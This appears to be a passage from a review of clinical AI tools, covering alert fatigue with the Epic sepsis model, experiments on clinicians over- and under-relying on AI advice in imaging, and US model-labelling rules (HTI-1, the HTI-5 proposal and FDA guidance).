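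Clinicians describe both mechanisms. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant recalled reading an alert the first time and knowing by the next day only that it was "not relevant to me". Others blamed the time and effort it takes to interpret each alert. Some said they stopped habitually dismissing alerts when their role changed or after they made an error, which suggests that attention can recover.

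Ancker and colleagues suggest a further explanation, probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it proves correct. This would be a poor strategy unless clinicians could tell from the chart or at the bedside which alerts deserved a response. If they responded to a random 14% of the 114 alerts in the worked example, they would reach only about two of the 16 septic patients.

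### The Epic sepsis model, before and after its revision

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of only 12%. At 7% prevalence, these figures imply that it flagged about 18% of hospitalizations, or roughly 7,000, and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

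The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) later supported the lower figure, finding a pooled value of 0.65 in three studies, though results differed widely between hospitals.

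Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone tested it independently. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could hardly have calculated its predictive value, but they may have noticed how rarely it helped. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure is close to the 12% predictive value, but it comes from a secondary account and can't show that clinicians were matching their responses to the model's accuracy.

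Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. The first used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The revision addressed that problem and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

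That study compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Evaluations at two other health systems used their own thresholds.

| Evaluation | Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation (2021) | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems (2026) | 1 | 60% | 7–14% |
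| Four health systems (2026) | 2 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham (2026) | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine (2026) | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version was better at all four sites, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected). Even at the best site, roughly three in four alerts were false. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a low alert threshold at Mass General Brigham caught most sepsis cases but flagged almost nine patients for each true case. False alerts can remain common even on wards with more sepsis, because the model may be less accurate there. In the same study, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive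 care.

These values count each patient once, but clinicians receive every alert a patient triggers. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, an unreviewed preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the Tufts figures both ways. They found about six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

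None of this shows how clinicians respond to the new version. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham the model ran without showing its scores to anyone, and the four-system study was not designed to measure its effect on patients.

### Removing alerts and silencing repeats

A hospital can reduce the burden by retiring alerts, ranking them, sending them to other staff, displaying them less obtrusively or filtering them by machine. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) describes research on reducing fatigue as limited. Counting alerts and overrides before and after a change is easier than finding out whether clinicians now pay more attention to the alerts that remain, and whether any patient needed one that disappeared.

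Retiring irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if clinicians don't change their behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The removal alone could explain this fall. The pharmacists originally accepted seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden, the same seven acceptances would make up 14% of the remaining 50, and the override rate would drop to 86%.

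To show that attention has recovered, a study has to compare how clinicians respond to the same alerts before and after the other alerts are removed. The two percentages also don't show whether an interaction that no longer triggered an alert harmed any child.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, but also that accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. The study counted alerts and did not measure what happened to septic patients during the pause.

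Ancker and colleagues favour a narrower reduction in alerts, in which the same clinician receives the same alert for the same patient less often. They didn't test this, but their records allow a rough estimate of its effect. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once accepted about one in 1,000 of its repeats, so silencing those repeats would have changed almost nothing. They accepted about 12% of repeated reminders, and some of those may have led to vaccines or tests that patients would otherwise have missed.

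Silencing alerts is riskier for a condition that develops over hours. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour rule reduced the model's ability to tell patients apart, lowering its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, which silences the alert when they are about to become ill. This simulation may overstate the danger, because a clinician who responded to the early alarm may keep watching that patient closely. Even so, a hospital that measured only alert volume would have judged the rule a clear success.

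A higher alert threshold misses more cases, and at least one team reported how many. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier screening process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For a new model, the team aimed to catch 80% of cases while flagging about 7.2% of patients without sepsis. The threshold it chose produced fewer false alarms than the target but caught only 76% of cases. This figure does not measure the harm that followed from the missed cases.

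### Changing who sees an alert, and how

Tiering ranks alerts by severity so that only the most serious interrupt. Clinicians in the Brigham and Women's interviews wanted this and accepted very prominent alerts when the safety risk was high. There is also indirect evidence that minor alerts draw attention away from important ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time.

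That association makes tiering plausible but doesn't show that it would have prevented those overrides. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a narrative review, describes tiering as feasible in single-site studies, but that doesn't establish that it is safe. An interaction that can be ranked low for most patients may be dangerous for one with kidney failure, so a study of safety would need to follow patients whose alerts had moved to a lower tier.

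Alerts can go to nurses or pharmacists, who may have more time or relevant expertise. Newton and colleagues found that nurses typically viewed decision support more favourably than doctors did. In the New York records, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. Higher acceptance isn't necessarily better, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to these alerts because they have less training in pharmacology.

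Routing alerts to other staff also leaves the alerts' predictive value unchanged. Pharmacists at the children's hospital overrode 93% of theirs, and nurses in Michigan complained about sepsis alerts. Any benefit has to come from the extra check. In the worked example, suppose a nurse reviews all 114 alerts, passes on 90% of the true ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. The doctor then receives about 34 alerts, of which 42% are correct. But the nurse has to check 114 patients, and wrongly dismisses the alerts for one or two of the 16 septic patients the model had found.

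In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend bedside nurse screening and team discussions for this purpose, but they did not test them. They cite a randomized emergency department project that sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, with the aim of giving antibiotics sooner. Comparing the whole arrangement with usual care can't show how much the pharmacists contributed, and faster antibiotics would not show whether staff had wrongly dismissed other alerts.

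The Seoul hospital's medication alerts do not interrupt the doctor. A coloured line of text appears under the order while the doctor is typing and disappears once the doctor corrects the order. Cha and colleagues considered their override rate of 61.9% low and suggested that this design might be the reason. But they counted a deleted order as an accepted alert, even if the doctor then placed it again, so the true rate may have been higher. They also did not assess whether overrides were appropriate, so they could not tell whether doctors had missed important warnings. The rise in overrides after a year suggests that non-interruptive alerts also lose doctors' attention.

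Machine-learned filtering suppresses alerts that a prescriber is likely to dismiss, based on that prescriber's past responses. The 2026 narrative review also lists this among the approaches that have proved feasible at single sites. But if doctors have been wrongly overriding correct alerts, a filter trained on their responses will remove those alerts and make the error permanent, while the low override rate makes the filter look successful. Training on reviewers' judgements of which alerts mattered would reduce this risk, but it requires chart review that most hospitals never do.

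A hospital could check any of these changes for missed harm by keeping the old alert running silently. The software would record each patient who would have triggered it, and reviewers would look for harm among those patients. They would also need a comparison group of patients whose clinicians still saw the alert, because some patients come to harm even when the clinician responds to it.

A better alert avoids some of these trade-offs. The commentary that reported the 13% acknowledgement rate contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University whose developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. A prospective study at several sites associated TREWS with lower sepsis mortality and faster antibiotic treatment. The commentary credits the collaboration with much of the difference, but acknowledges that the systems also differ in training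 data, predicted outcome and hospital support. The contrast therefore can't show that involving clinicians kept them responding.

### One more repeated message

If a note appeared beside every sepsis score for patients receiving cancer treatment, clinicians would see it repeatedly. With a new score every 15 minutes, the note could appear 96 times per patient per day. No clinician would see it every time, but one who opened the charts of four such patients five times each during a shift would see it 20 times, and 16 of those would be repeats under Ancker and colleagues' definition.

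The note can have a low predictive value too. If the model is still right about three in four affected patients, the note appears beside a correct prediction three times out of four. Each time clinicians read it, check the patient and find that the score was right, they have in effect answered a false alarm. After enough of these checks, they may stop reading the note, including when the score is wrong.

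It is uncertain how quickly this would happen. Ancker and colleagues studied reminders that recommended a specific action and appeared when clinicians opened a chart, whereas a note about a score can stay on the screen without interrupting and often recommends nothing definite. Such a note should take less attention, but it is also easier to overlook. Showing it only when it might change a decision, for instance when a patient on chemotherapy has a fever and a reassuringly low score, would reduce the repetition. The software would then need a reliable record of both the treatment and the fever, and the note would not appear for a patient whose sepsis began without a fever.

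## How far do clinicians follow a wrong prediction when nobody has warned them?

A warning about a model's limits can prevent only the errors that clinicians would make without the warning. In the best-known experiments, doctors who received wrong advice and no warning gave a wrong answer about half the time or more. Some of them would have been wrong even without the advice. In experiments that recorded clinicians' opinions before showing them the advice, they rejected correct suggestions more often than they followed wrong ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and archived scans, where no patient depended on the answer.

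### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from the US and Canada. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays online, with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, then rated the advice and gave a diagnosis. The advice was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

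Among the radiologists, 27.5% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong and 28.3% got both right, an error rate of about 50%. Among the other physicians, 41.7% got both wrong and 17.3% got both right, an error rate of about 62%. The stated source of the advice made no difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to be misled by it, so asking clinicians how much they trust a tool may be a poor way to learn how far they follow it.

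Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify such people. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, a quarter would get both wrong by chance, and the observed share was only slightly higher. None of the characteristics the team measured predicted who would be misled, and the type of case seems to have mattered more. Inaccurate advice greatly reduced accuracy on two X-rays where the abnormality lay in areas that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

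*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found an even larger gap in an experiment with a simulated AI product. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The product's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
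|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-percentage-point difference in the first row does not measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone, because it compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not readings with and without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figure in the first column, and the readers would have rated some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly even without AI. Gaube and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, because every participant received advice on every case.

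### How many of the errors did the advice cause?

Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires clinicians to read the same cases without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones.

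The false markings therefore changed about 40% of the inexperienced readers' ratings. Even without the markings, these readers had some suspicion about more than a third of the scans, and a study with no unaided reading would have attributed that suspicion to the AI too. The experiment had only 30 readings per group in each condition.

Wrong predictions can also cause omission errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, but the result is relevant to sepsis scores that stay low in patients who have sepsis.

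Experience seems to help in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but studies of older software that marks suspicious areas are less reassuring. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study in which such software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Readers who find most cancers unaided make more correct decisions that the software could change to wrong ones. The paper also cites population-scale evidence that accuracy was lower with the software (AUROC 0.871) than without it (0.919).

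### When outcomes contradict the prediction

Two experiments published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026 cast doubt on whether clinicians will discover a model's weaknesses by themselves from what happens to their patients. According to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), doctors treated patients with a fictitious disease, whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the supposedly sensitive patients and moderately effective in the others.

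In the second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the drug, and the doctors made the same mistake. Aranzazu Viñas, the psychologist who led the research, attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated.

The doctors' prescribing may have strengthened the illusion, because they gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labeled sensitive. Suppose 60% of patients recover regardless of treatment. If a doctor treats 80 of 100 "sensitive" patients and 20 of 100 others, 48 of the treated "sensitive" patients will recover, compared with 12 of the other treated patients. A doctor who counts these recoveries without comparing the rates will conclude that the AI was right.

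These experiments probably exaggerate the problem in some specialties. Doctors can't use what they know when the disease is fictitious, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may be weaker where doctors constantly adjust treatment. The problem also need not be specific to AI. Lay people made much the same errors in the team's earlier research, and the doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice as readily when they believed a human had given it. On the other hand, doctors on a real ward often get worse feedback than in an experiment, and may never hear what happened to a patient who moved to another unit.

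### Agreement in practice

The largest dataset from actual care concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans at eight sites of an academic health system, which introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 84% of the scans the AI flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results.

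How often radiologists agree with a model's flags does not show how often their decisions are correct. If 84 of 100 flags are right, a radiologist who accepts 84 may have accepted exactly the right ones, but could also have accepted ten wrong flags (over-reliance) and rejected ten right ones (under-reliance). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues took the diagnoses from the radiologists' own reports, so they had no independent way to check the flags or the radiologists.

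Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, a change that is just as hard to interpret. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the tool to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The share of scans with a diagnosed embolism was 10.1% before the tool arrived and 10.3% afterwards. This is evidence against a large rise in false diagnoses, unless the tool also led radiologists to reject a similar number of diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

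Radiologists who often disagree with the AI aren't necessarily careful readers either. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image behind a flag. Those who did so for about a quarter of flags agreed with the AI most often, in 91% of flagged scans. Those who rarely looked (8% of flags) and those who looked most (45%) both agreed in about 81%. The radiologists who rarely looked may have bypassed the tool, while those who looked most may have examined its evidence and found fault with it.

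Follow-up scans suggest that radiologists were wrong to reject some of the AI's flags. Among patients whose radiologist had rejected a flag and who had another scan within 30 days, about 31% were then diagnosed with an embolism that the AI also flagged. This figure can't be used as an error rate, because some of those clots may have been new and only 3.8% of all patients returned for a second scan.

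### Clinicians who reject correct advice

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the X-ray and mammography experiments. They pooled six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. Participants first recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. In the five simulations with a stated accuracy, the AI was right in 78% or 80% of cases.

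This design lets researchers count directly how often clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, and how often they kept a wrong diagnosis despite a right suggestion. Participants changed their answer in only 28% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. The pooled odds imply that they gave up a right diagnosis about one time in six when the AI was wrong, and kept a wrong diagnosis about two times in three when the AI was right. The paper reports two slightly different sets of pooled odds, but both give roughly these figures.

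An example shows why the second error lowered accuracy more. Suppose clinicians are right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI in 80, and that their errors are unrelated. The AI could then correct clinicians in 20 cases and mislead them in 15. At the rates above, clinicians would leave about 13 of their own errors uncorrected and make two or three new ones. Accuracy would rise by about four points, close to the average gain in the simulations, which the paper gives as 2 points in one place and 3.5 in another. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they may not be.

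Under-reliance was greatest among the 12 radiologists who read knee scans. The spinal X-rays were the exception, but only seven specialists read them, at 12 images each.

The paper also proposes a score for appropriate reliance, which averaged 28%. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, call this "well below chance", but the score can't be compared with a coin toss, because when the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence then rises. A doctor who was already completely certain lowers the score in such a case, since their confidence can't rise.

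Other experiments also found under-reliance, so it isn't confined to one specialty or research group. Human-AI Coevolution, an online research digest, summarizes one in which dermatologists classified skin lesions. Their "relative AI reliance" was 10% and their "self-reliance" 86%. In this field, the first term usually means the share of wrong initial answers that people correct after right advice, and the second the share of right initial answers that they keep after wrong advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions about chest X-rays.

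### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. The X-ray experiment counted every wrong diagnosis that followed wrong advice, including those the doctor would have made alone. Cabitza and colleagues count over-reliance only when a clinician starts with the right answer and gives it up. Suppose their participants would have been wrong in 30% of cases unaided. With wrong advice, those answers would have stayed wrong, and participants would have abandoned one in six of their right answers. They would then have been wrong in about 42% of cases, which is not far from the 50% among Gaube and colleagues' radiologists.

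It probably also matters whether clinicians see the prediction before or after forming their own opinion. People who have written down a diagnosis tend to defend it, while people who see a suggestion first may look mainly for signs that confirm it. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually review a case before they ask a colleague, and suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. Most sepsis scores are on the screen whether or not the clinician has examined the patient, so the experiments that showed advice first are the closer comparison. In the embolism data, alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so many radiologists may already have started to form an opinion.

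Experts also have more reason to trust their own judgment. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research suggesting that inexperienced clinicians follow wrong advice more often because they notice fewer of its errors, and that experts may dismiss correct advice. In several of the simulations, specialists worked in their own field, while Gaube and colleagues' internal and emergency physicians read images that radiologists know better.

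How hard the advice is to check could matter as much as expertise. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the clinician knows where to look, but a clinician who doubts a sepsis score of 60 has to reassess the whole patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that clinicians benefit most from advice they can check easily, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it is right, experiments with images may underestimate how much clinicians over-rely on risk scores.

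In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that users accepted more recommendations when the software's stated confidence was high, even if the recommendations were wrong, and that low stated confidence led them to reject accurate ones. Experiments that present every recommendation with the same confidence can't measure this effect.

Incentives are the hardest difference to assess, because simulations remove most of them. A participant who follows wrong advice harms nobody, and may put less effort into checking it than a doctor would at work. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiology society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician could face a claim for rejecting a right recommendation as well as for following a wrong one. If rejection looks worse in court, a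 doctor may defer to the software despite doubts. Time pressure could have the same effect, since agreeing is usually quicker than writing down why the software is wrong.

### What artificial error rates do to the estimates

These experiments include far more wrong predictions than a radiologist using a good screening tool would see, because researchers need many of them to measure how people respond. The AI was wrong in about 20% of cases in most of Cabitza and colleagues' simulations, 25% in the X-ray experiment and 30% in the mammography test set. The aneurysm counts imply false markings on half of the scans, and half of the vignettes in a trial with physicians trained in AI literacy contained errors.

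Overall accuracy depends on how often the predictions are wrong. The table below applies Dratsch and colleagues' results to other error rates, assuming that the error rate doesn't change how readers respond to each suggestion.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Correct ratings, inexperienced readers | Correct ratings, very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 30%, as in the experiment | 62% | 71% |
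| 5% | 77% | 80% |

When 5% of suggestions are wrong, the wrong ones do much less damage overall, but an inexperienced reader who sees one is still wrong four times out of five.

People who notice frequent errors may become suspicious of every suggestion, so an experiment with many errors could underestimate how readily clinicians follow a rare wrong prediction and overestimate how often they reject correct ones. When errors are rare, months of correct predictions give clinicians good reason to stop checking. The fall in rejected embolism flags from 30% to 12% could mean that clinicians were checking less, but it fits justified trust equally well. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the error rate between groups while keeping the wrong cases the same.

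A high error rate is also more realistic when the model has a known limitation. If a sepsis model is wrong about one in four patients receiving cancer treatment, the X-ray experiment matches the error rate in that group. Unlike the experiment's participants, though, clinicians would see these patients scattered among many others for whom the model works well, and would carry over the trust they had formed with the larger group.

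These estimates also set an upper limit on the benefit of a warning. If a changed rating counts as an error, false markings misled the inexperienced aneurysm readers in 40% of cases. Suppose a warning prevented all of those errors, and the model was right about three affected patients in four. Under the three-to-one trade-off described earlier, the warning would still do more good than harm if it made readers reject up to an additional 13% of the correct predictions. At the one-in-six rate in Cabitza and colleagues' simulations, that limit falls to less than 6%, and those clinicians were already rejecting most of the advice that could have corrected them. The very experienced aneurysm readers showed no over-reliance, so a warning could only have made their decisions worse.

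## What are clinicians told about a model's limits, and does the information reach them?

Since January 2025, US rules have required companies that sell certified health record software to describe the known limitations of the predictive models they supply with it. The rules don't require clinicians to read the description, and each hospital decides who can open it. A proposal from December 2025 would remove the requirement.

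### What a label contains

Google introduced the model card, a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Sendak and colleagues later adapted it for clinicians as the Model Facts label, which aims to tell them "how, when, how not, and when not to use model output". The label also borrows from drug fact boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and risks for patients. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that model cards are more technical, because developers use them to communicate with one another, and give clinicians little guidance they can act on.

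An accurate model can still give bad advice when it is used for patients it wasn't designed for. Mingels and colleagues cite the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. In one study, researchers used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

A label for the sepsis model might contain the entries below. The performance figures come from the earlier worked example, in which 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the other details are invented.

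| Part of the label | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk of sepsis in adult inpatients, to prompt an earlier examination. Does not diagnose sepsis. |
| Training population | Adults admitted to general hospitals. Few were receiving chemotherapy. |
| Performance | Flags 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Of every 100 alerts, about 14 are correct. |
| Out-of-scope uses | Patients under 18. Decisions about when to stop antibiotics. |

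The warning lines could read:

- Caution: this score is less reliable in patients receiving cancer treatment. It is wrong for about one in four of them, compared with one in ten patients overall.
- A low score does not rule out sepsis in these patients. If you suspect an infection, examine the patient and order blood cultures, whatever the score.
- Ignore any score from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet.

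The hospital may not have enough data to support the claim that the model does worse in cancer patients. Suppose it treats 500 patients with chemotherapy in a year, 20 of them develop sepsis, and the model flags 12. The model's sensitivity in this group is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That range includes the 80% in the performance entry, so the hospital could not establish the claim from a year of records. It would have to wait for more cases or pool its records with those of other hospitals.

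### What US rules require, and who can see it

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the program that certifies health record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC's 2024 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1), introduced the disclosure requirement.

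HTI-1 requires developers to provide "source attributes", which are facts about how a decision support tool works, how well it performs and how clinicians should use it. There are 13 attributes for rule-based tools and 31 for predictive models. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lets developers mark some attributes as unavailable.

| Subject | Fields for a predictive model | Fields the developer may mark as unavailable |
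|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose, intended patients and users | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-scope uses and known limitations | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps to ensure fairness | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | 4 |
| Measures of performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after introduction | 4 | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The developer must complete both fields on out-of-scope uses and limitations, but can list only the limitations it knows about. Most of the 11 optional fields concern tests on patients at other hospitals or at the hospital using the tool, and such tests would reveal that a tool performs poorly in cancer patients. A developer that has never run them can mark the fields as unavailable and will probably have fewer limitations to report. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a guide for clinicians,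 advises them to treat missing information as evidence about the tool's quality.

ONC's *Decision support* explains that the developer must complete the fields for every predictive model it supplies as part of a certified product, even if another company built the model. If the hospital builds a model or buys one elsewhere, the record software must offer the same fields, but the developer doesn't have to fill them in. The software must also let the hospital edit the entries and add new ones, so a hospital that discovers a weakness in its sepsis model can record it in the official label.

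Clinicians may not see this information, because the regulation requires only that "a limited set of identified users" can open the source attributes. ONC explains that all clinical users can have access, but that who gets it, where and when is a "customer-level decision", and it urges clinicians to make sure their organization grants it. It describes reviewing the attributes as best practice, not a requirement.

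Clinicians also need a way to report a model's weaknesses to its developer, because they may notice them first. HTI-1 requires a way for users to send feedback, which the software stores with the action they took, the date and the location, but ONC applies this requirement only to rule-based tools. An oncologist who sees the sepsis score miss several infected patients may have to rely on whatever reporting channel the hospital has set up.

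### The proposal to remove the requirement

ONC published its proposed rule HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on December 29, 2025, and accepted comments until February 27, 2026. The rule would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). One revision would remove the source attribute requirements for predictive models, which ONC now calls the "model card" requirements. Developers would also no longer have to analyze and manage the risks of these models for certification, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*.

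ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, justifies the removals as a group, on the grounds that the criteria duplicate other regulations, impede innovation, or cover capabilities already well established in the market. It does not specify which reason applies to model cards. Digital Health Insights reports that the administration has also presented the changes as necessary for American competitiveness in AI.

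None of these reasons is about whether the labels help hospitals or clinicians. If hospitals rarely use the labels, removing them would save developers work with little harm to patients. But if hospitals rely on them to choose and configure models, removing them would mean negotiating for the same information in each contract, which is harder for small hospitals than for large ones. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, calls the requirements narrow but counts them among the only federal transparency protections for AI in health care.

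In late August 2026, ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the existing duties continued to apply. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers not to remove their model cards early. Developers would have little reason to keep the cards once a final rule was published, because this part of the proposal would take effect that day.

### Whether clinicians have time to check

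The FDA considers both what developers disclose and whether clinicians can use it. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely primarily on their own judgment.

In nonbinding guidance from January 2026, the FDA recommends how to meet this criterion. The software or its label should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to see limitations, such as groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable. The FDA also recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians.

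Some of this information should accompany the output for each patient, including whether any data are missing or unexpected. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts. It also displays limitations such as the number of days without data. A sepsis score could come with a note that the patient has no recent blood count.

A developer that discloses too little can lose the exemption. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its label includes the number of training cases (100,000) and sites (10) but omits details such as the patients' breast density and ethnicity. Clinicians therefore can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients, so the FDA considers the software a device. The fourth criterion gives developers a reason to write fuller labels, but because it concerns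 what the software allows clinicians to do, a developer can meet it even if few clinicians open the label.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion regardless of its label, because the FDA considers clinicians making such decisions unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper, which is weak evidence about hospital care.

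By this reasoning, an alarm for sepsis is a device, and the FDA lists one among its examples. Under the guidance, oversight can also depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that uses data such as blood pressure and smoking status to estimate the future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains subject to FDA oversight.

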